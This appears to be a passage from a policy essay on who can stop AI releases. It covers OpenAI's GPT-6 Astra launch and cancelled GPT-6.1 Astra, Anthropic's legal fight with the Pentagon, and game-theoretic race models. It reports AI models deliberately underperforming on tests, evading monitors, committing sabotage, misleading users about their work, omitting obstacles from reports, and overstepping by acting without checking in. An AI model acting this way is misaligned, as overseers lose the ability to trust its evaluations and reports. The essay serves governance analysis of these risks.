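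Other results were more worrying. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and this had become harder with Astra. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules in the first place. That argument is reasonable if the tests of Astra's behaviour are reliable, but they are less reliable when a model can do badly on purpose without being caught.

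According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This account leaves out the Safety and Security Committee, which could have blocked the release. The public can't tell whether the committee reviewed the decision and agreed with it, asked for changes in August, or did neither.

Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. A small group of organisations got it first, and paying customers followed within days. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 a few days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, so OpenAI's main competitor briefly had the newest models.

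The larger setback may have been to research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". The company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and did not restart one large training run until August 28. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for any of this.

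David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thought the company was still moving too fast. He resigned and argued in an essay that October that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

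On September 28, OpenAI withheld a finished model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its researchers noticed worrying behaviour in internal tests. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without checking with the user and used outside tools when this could be risky. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but it overstepped more.

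The decision came the day before Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference, and the company was also sending its president to a meeting of AI executives at the White House. The timing could have made caution more embarrassing but also more attractive. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Releasing a model with a known tendency to overstep would have been hard to defend that week.

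Cancelling the model probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, and the company hoped to build later models on the cancelled one's base. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than they would have for an October release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Investors don't seem to have been put off. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

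OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity too. It was the first model the company released to customers with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the safety report at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was unimpressed by several of the results. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

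Misleading reports were one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The replacement may still have been much better than the cancelled model in this respect, so its release doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. But outsiders can't check whether it was better without comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra. They also can't tell from the quoted ratings who approved the release, because OpenAI writes only that "we determined" them.

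### How many vetoes have companies used?

The Safety and Security Committee is the body most likely to have vetoed a release, and for a long time it disclosed nothing. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The most specific disclosure since then is his court testimony about two delays the committee requested, neither of which was contested.

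| Case | Who decided | How long it lasted | Did management object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Less than five days | Yes, but it was not about a release |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Altman announced it for the company | About three weeks | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | About two months until a safer version | No sign of it |
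| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Less than four weeks from the first warning | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Cancelled, with a replacement seven weeks later | No sign of it |
| Two unidentified OpenAI models | The Safety and Security Committee asked for delays | Unknown | No, according to Kolter |

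No veto is therefore known to have held against management's wishes. The two delays that Kolter mentioned come closest, because the committee started them, but nobody objected. They might also overlap with publicly known delays, so adding them to the other cases could count some delays twice.

The true number may be higher. Companies have little reason to publicise an internal fight, and executives who expect a refusal may withdraw a model before the committee votes, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies are also more likely to announce decisions that make them look responsible, so the list probably overrepresents voluntary delays relative to disputes.

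In one known case, three OpenAI researchers asked for a much broader stop. They wrote to members of the board and the company's safety committees, calling for OpenAI to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. OpenAI dismissed all three, and they published the letter in October 2026. The company denied that their safety concerns played any part in the dismissals and agreed with the letter's basic aim of keeping advanced models open to monitoring. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the following month. Outsiders don't know whether the Safety and Security Committee considered the request.

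Some employees can now stop work without asking the board. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is unusual at AI companies. But the rule applies to training runs and tests, and pausing one for an afternoon costs far less than withholding a product.

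### Is restricted access a cheaper substitute?

Restricting access to a model nearly always hurts the company less than blocking its release. Anthropic could still sell Mythos Preview to some of the largest technology companies and a major bank while smaller customers waited. Most of the customers with the most power to punish a refusal got access, whereas a full block would have refused them all.

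OpenAI imposed an even narrower restriction, selling GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserving the model's advanced hacking abilities for vetted security teams through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a known flaw, compared with 92% for the vetted teams' version. Lawyers or accountants would hardly notice the difference, though the safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that this could happen even in tasks unrelated to security.

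Restricted access is a good substitute for a block when the main danger is that the wrong person will use the model. It gives defenders a useful head start until another developer sells the same abilities without limits. It depends on effective vetting and on customers keeping their accounts secure. It helps much less when the danger comes from the model itself. Choosing customers carefully would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from misleading them about its work, or prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

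## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, insisting on two limits. The department then barred the company from military work, and President Trump ordered the rest of the federal government to stop using its products. Anthropic has kept both limits. It has won one lawsuit over the exclusion and lost another, so civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Defense Department can still exclude it from the department's own work.

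### From the first contract to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the lawsuit that Anthropic won, set out the mostly undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that three other American AI companies signed contracts with the same maximum value that month.

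Both limits were already in place by then. The department used Claude Gov, a special version of the model, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), it also allowed weapons development. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision to fire.

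In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

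On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. The order made the dispute much harder to settle. Michael could no longer treat Anthropic's limits as one supplier's unusual terms, because the department had decided that no AI supplier should have a contractual veto over it.

The argument then became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software vendors about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState reports that the operation was the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to press articles that Anthropic submitted to the court. It isn't clear whether the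 executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the job itself. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it. But defence officials wondered whether Anthropic might object next time.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also told Amodei that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

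Amodei refused in a public statement on Thursday. On Friday at 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments like Defense would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

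Agencies obeyed quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The formal justification came later, in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed two designations under two different laws on Tuesday, and Anthropic received the notices on Wednesday. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close", but they never signed it. On Thursday the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

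### The department's case

The department's main argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts enforce them. On this view, a software supplier has no business forbidding a lawful use, and if it thinks the law is too loose, it should ask Congress to tighten it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He exaggerated, since the company had asked for two limits and no general say over operations. But its executives, whom nobody had elected, did want a veto within those limits.

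The department also had a practical reason for concern, because officers plan operations around equipment they expect to work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of such important technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then face uncertainty during their work. Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a court brief supporting the department.

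Limits that look clear in a contract can be hard to apply. People could reasonably disagree about how much data collection amounts to mass surveillance, or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders raised the idea of settling such questions by having the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael saw a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. An officer would understandably not want to depend on reaching someone at a technology company.

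In his memo, he raised a deeper worry about the model itself. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, and neither they nor their customers can fully inspect the result. A company with strong views about how the armed forces should behave could train the next version to refuse some tasks, and the department might not find out until it needed those tasks done. Testing would help, but it might not reveal everything a model would do if the model can do badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could.

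But this worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Distrust was the only remaining reason to single out Anthropic. The department could point to the company's insistence on its limits, its public criticism and the executive's question about the January operation, but it had no evidence that Anthropic had ever interfered with a military system or planned to.

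### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly technical. Language models sometimes make mistakes or act against their developers' intentions, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might mean. He presented the limits as based on the company's knowledge of its own models, not as second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

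This is a good reason to listen to a supplier, because the people who built a model usually know more about how it fails, but it's a weaker reason to give the supplier the final say. The department tests every version of Claude before using it, and has its own experience of deciding when a weapon is ready. The argument will also weaken as models improve, unless Anthropic and the department agree in advance on what counts as reliable enough.

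The surveillance limit has a different basis. Anthropic made a technical argument, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and Harris and Cho quote its view that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A perfectly reliable model wouldn't remove that objection and might strengthen it. The department's argument about elected government is strongest here, because Anthropic was asking it to accept a stricter rule than Congress had passed.

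But a company can decline a sale without winning that argument. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic objected to being given a designation meant for hostile actors on top of losing the business, and to orders that went far beyond the department's own purchases. It argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

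I think the two sides' best arguments are compatible. The department has good reasons not to depend on a supplier that forbids lawful uses, and Anthropic has good reasons to forbid them. These reasons support ending the contract in the ordinary way. They don't justify forcing a company that makes military boots to stop using Claude for its accounts, which Hegseth's first order, as written, required. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order that.

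### How much control did Anthropic have?

The department's fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation turned out to be mistaken. Once the department had installed a version of Claude on its systems, Anthropic couldn't change it, shut it down or see what the department asked it to do. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The company could change the model's behaviour only by training a new model, which the department would test before deciding whether to install.

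The two limits on Claude Gov were contractual promises, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the department had secretly broken them, the company probably wouldn't have known. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic had formal authority over these uses but hardly any real authority. Its veto depended on the department keeping its word, or on someone inside the department objecting to a breach.

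The limits mattered so much to both sides partly because officials generally try to comply with contracts, and an explicit prohibition gives their lawyers something to cite. The limits also affected what Anthropic would be willing to build next, since a company that has promised itself not to support autonomous weapons is unlikely to train a model to operate them. The department's eventual argument was closer to this second reason. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions.

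The change created another problem for the government. Its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to fit its moral views, whatever rights the contract gave the department. But Hegseth had offered to drop the designation if Anthropic accepted the department's terms on February 27, which wouldn't have removed that risk.

### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) that a company excluded under the 2018 supply-chain statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, before Lin in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

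| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but ending with "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
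| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in November | Blocked | In force while the full court considers a rehearing |

Congress wrote § 3252 in 2010 to deal with attacks on military computer systems. Lin held that it covers covert acts like planting malicious code, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She thought the department's reading would let a defence secretary apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

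The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth's letters only asserted that there weren't any. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Hegseth instead relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time and trying to get Anthropic to change its terms.

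The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product works, and Katsas considered that enough to count as manipulation. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant under this law. RedState quotes him describing the manipulation as a "certainty" rather than just a risk. The majority said it could accept Lin's conclusion about § 3252, because that statute's terms "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" in the 2018 law don't.

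By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The majority also cited past refusals of government tasks. The refusals described in Lin's order happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

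Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive or subversive acts. On her reading, a company that openly enforces lawful restrictions in good faith isn't a supply-chain risk. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* attributes the opposite view to her.) She had signalled her view at the hearing in May, when she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

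Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review) goes further, pointing out that a company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could "deny" the government its software, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" it. Those are standard features of commercial software. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

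I find Henderson's reading more convincing because nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse something. If that counts as manipulation, the law covers all of them, and whether one is excluded depends on whether the secretary objects to its particular refusals. Katsas's reading does fit the word "manipulate" on its own, though, and a government might reasonably want to exclude a product for what it does, whatever its maker intends.

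### Was Anthropic punished for refusing or for speaking?

The difference between the two statutes can't explain everything, because the courts also disagreed about the government's motive despite looking at largely the same events.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that it hadn't shown this. In his announcement, Hegseth complained about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the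 department had called them a security risk.

Lin also gave weight to the government's continued interest in working with Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. She thought officials who truly feared sabotage wouldn't have done these things.

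The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing negotiations, deciding that the department acted because Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term. According to National Law Review, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department kept pursuing a deal after the company published articles calling for limits. The court had taken a similar view on April 8, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. In that order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court named the company's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

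I suspect that both the refusal and the company's public statements mattered. Hegseth probably would not have designated Anthropic if it had accepted his terms, no matter how much its chief executive wrote about surveillance. But the memo's wording makes it hard to believe that the public statements played no part, and they may explain why the punishment went so far. A department worried only about reliability would have had little reason to stop its suppliers from buying Claude for unrelated work.

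If a company uses a contractual veto, Lin's free speech ruling protects what it says about its refusal but not the refusal itself. She made clear that the department could stop using Claude and choose another supplier. A company that refused quietly would have to rely on her narrower holding that § 3252 doesn't cover open disagreement over contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit has held that § 4713 does cover such disagreement.

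The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. Anthropic had pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it, which makes the urgency harder to understand. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

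### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). As of November 20, the court hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

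The government also appealed Lin's temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. ruling, so no appeals court has yet reviewed Lin's finding on retaliation.

Anthropic's victory in California gives it limited protection while the other designation stands. According to lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government only had to win once. The department can use a standard contract clause to prohibit contractors from using Claude in their work for it, and many contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Claude.

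The clause covers products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract". It's unclear whether that includes, for example, Claude-based personnel software that handles the records of people working on a military project. Large contractors could try to separate their military work from everything else, but National Law Review expects some to find it easier to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The exclusion can therefore cost Anthropic sales that the government has no power to forbid.

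### What did the exclusion cost?

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose, worth at most an average of $100 million a year. The company told Lin that if all the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. It forecast that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion fall would be 20 times the contract's annual value.

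Anthropic quickly lost some business. A partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's actions meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

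But the forecast was never fully tested. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings lasted 27 days before Lin suspended it, along with Trump's order to civilian agencies. After that, only the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. The estimate of billions in losses came from Anthropic, which was asking a court for help and had strong reason to take the worst case seriously.

The government argued that Anthropic hadn't suffered much, citing reports of its growing revenue in April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. The D.C. Circuit majority was more impressed by a reported valuation of over $900 billion. That figure shows that losing the department didn't cripple Anthropic, which went on to file for a stock-market listing in October. But investors were valuing the whole business at a time of very fast growth, so its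 valuation could have risen even if the exclusion cost it billions in earnings.

Anthropic also gained customers. Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted, alongside greater caution among contractors. Many people evidently liked that the company had stood up to the Pentagon. Support in court was also unusually broad. The docket lists former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Few refusals would attract this much sympathy, and a safety officer who delays a model because of an obscure test result can't expect the delay to bring in new customers.

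*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in which Amodei later counted the dispute among the decisions that showed Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had required sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. I doubt that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for the publicity. Hegseth had already threatened to cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, and the company couldn't have known how the courts or the public would react.

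The Commerce Department also reportedly imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 12 and lifted them on June 30. Those models raised security concerns of their own, so attributing the controls to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms would be a mistake without evidence of a connection.

### Who took the business?

The department had little trouble finding other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of Hegseth's order. By May 1, about nine weeks later, the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic was not among them.

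Under Hegseth's January order, new contracts should allow any lawful use. OpenAI nevertheless said its agreement included safeguards. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He wrote the memo the day Anthropic lost the business to a competitor, so his judgement needs checking against the agreement's terms.

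The most useful test is who decides in a disputed case. Suppose the department wants to analyse a huge collection of commercially available data about Americans, and its lawyers conclude that this is legal. Anthropic's limit would prohibit the project if it amounted to mass surveillance, while a supplier whose only limit was existing law would have to allow it. Anthropic would then have a contractual veto that the other supplier lacked, even if both publicly opposed mass domestic surveillance.

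A technical safeguard could make OpenAI's position stronger than this suggests. If OpenAI can run a filter that blocks a lawful request, it has a kind of control that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. But then the department would have accepted from OpenAI nearly what it called an unacceptable risk from Anthropic, and Katsas's definition of manipulation would seem to cover the filter. If the department can switch the filter off or overrule it, the safeguard may still prevent mistakes, but it isn't a veto. Neither court had to decide which arrangement describes OpenAI's agreement.

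Replacing Claude doesn't prove that the department is now using other companies' models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin's findings include no plan to use Claude for either, and the department said it wanted to decide for itself within the law. Laws on surveillance and the conduct of war still apply. But the department is no longer bound by Anthropic's restrictions, an additional barrier that would have remained even if its lawyers changed their minds about what those laws allow.

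### What survived?

Anthropic kept its two limits as company policy, even though it dropped its older commitment to pause development in the same week that it refused Hegseth's terms. But a limit on how a customer uses Claude has no effect once the customer stops using it. The department's deadline for removing Anthropic's products was September 1, and after that the limits could protect people only where some part of the government still used Claude.

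The contract has fared worse, and accounts conflict on whether it is still in place. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the department cancelled its agreements with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued before Lin in the summer that the company's federal contracts were still in place. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because both rulings leave the department free to spend the money elsewhere.

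Much more of the market remained open to Anthropic. Lin found that eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully in ordering staff to stop using Anthropic's products. Those agencies can use the products again but don't have to. Some officials were keen to work with the company even during the dispute. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, although the agency is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk.

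Mythos may explain why the government was inconsistent. At the time, no other company sold anything quite like it, so agencies that needed its abilities had a reason to overlook the dispute. Anthropic had much less leverage over ordinary chat and analysis, where the department could replace Claude within weeks. A supplier can probably enforce its limits as long as it has something the customer badly wants and can't get elsewhere. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September weakened that advantage.

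Anthropic could afford several lawsuits and had other customers, and a judge suspended most of the measures within a month. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might not last long enough to win. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open discussion of AI's risks.

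A rehearing could reduce that fear without restoring the veto. If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's reading, the department would need evidence of deceptive or subversive conduct before it could designate a supplier under the 2018 law. But the department could still insist on "any lawful use" in every contract and buy from companies that agree.

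## Why does competition weaken a promise to stop?

A company that withholds its own model faces much the same problem Anthropic faced when the Defense Department replaced Claude. Some of the people waiting for the model will use a rival's instead, and the rival may have been less careful. The company loses business by stopping, and it can also argue, sometimes correctly, that stopping would make nobody safer.

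### When does holding back increase the risk?

Suppose that a company has finished a model and is considering a month's delay. If it releases the model now, the chance of serious harm during that month is r. If it waits, a share s of the people who would have used the model switch to a rival's, and the rest do without. Write q for the risk that the rival's model would carry if all of them used it. The delay replaces a risk of r with a risk of s × q, so it makes things worse only if

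s × q > r.

Suppose 80% of users switch to a rival during a delay, and the company's own model carries a 2% risk. The delay raises the total risk to 2.4% if the rival's model carries a 3% risk, but lowers it to 1.6% if the rival's model also carries a 2% risk. The break-even point is a rival risk of 2.5%, so a rival that is only slightly more careless doesn't make the delay harmful, and one that is equally careful never can.

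This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. That is reasonable for everyday errors, since twice as many users probably means about twice as many incidents, but much less reasonable for a biological attack. One attacker is enough, and people planning an attack may be more willing than ordinary customers to switch to the rival. The calculation also assumes that the rival's safeguards are fixed and that people who wait run no risk in the meantime, and it leaves out any good the model would have done.

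The calculation also covers only the first month, and what happens afterwards can matter more. Suppose the company uses the delay to halve its model's risk to 1% a month, while the rival's stays at 3%. If the company had released the unimproved model instead, the monthly risks over a year would add up to about 24 percentage points. With the delay, they add up to about 13 points if the lost users come back once the improved model is on sale, but 31 points if they never do. A delay that looks harmful in its first month can therefore greatly reduce the total risk over the year, provided the company gets its customers back.

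### What does it cost to keep saying no?

The person or committee that holds a veto also worries about losing it after using it. If each use carries a 20% chance of losing the power, they have about a 51% chance of still having it after three uses and a 33% chance after five (0.8⁵). If the risk were 5% per use, they would have about a 77% chance of still having it after five.

These percentages are only illustrations, calculated as if each use of the veto had the same odds regardless of earlier uses. In practice, one successful stop might make the next easier because colleagues get used to the idea, or harder because they run out of patience.

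A holder who expects to lose the power eventually by using it has a reason to use it sparingly. If each use carries a 20% chance of losing the power, stopping a release is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a fifth of the harm the power could prevent later. This reasoning is sensible for someone who wants to do the most good over several years, but it means letting some moderately dangerous models through. Competition makes the problem worse, because the holder is more likely to be removed over a stop that makes the company lose its lead than over a short delay to a minor product.

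### Why would companies race if they all fear the result?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

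Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all end up choosing the same safety level, x. By cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth xe to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The teams reach an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, when xe/µ equals 1/n. That gives

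x = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two teams compete, and µ (how much skill matters) and e (how much a team minds losing) both equal 1. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take every precaution and the chance of disaster would be zero. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill matters more.

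In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader with a rival close behind. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also identifies an opposite effect, since teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

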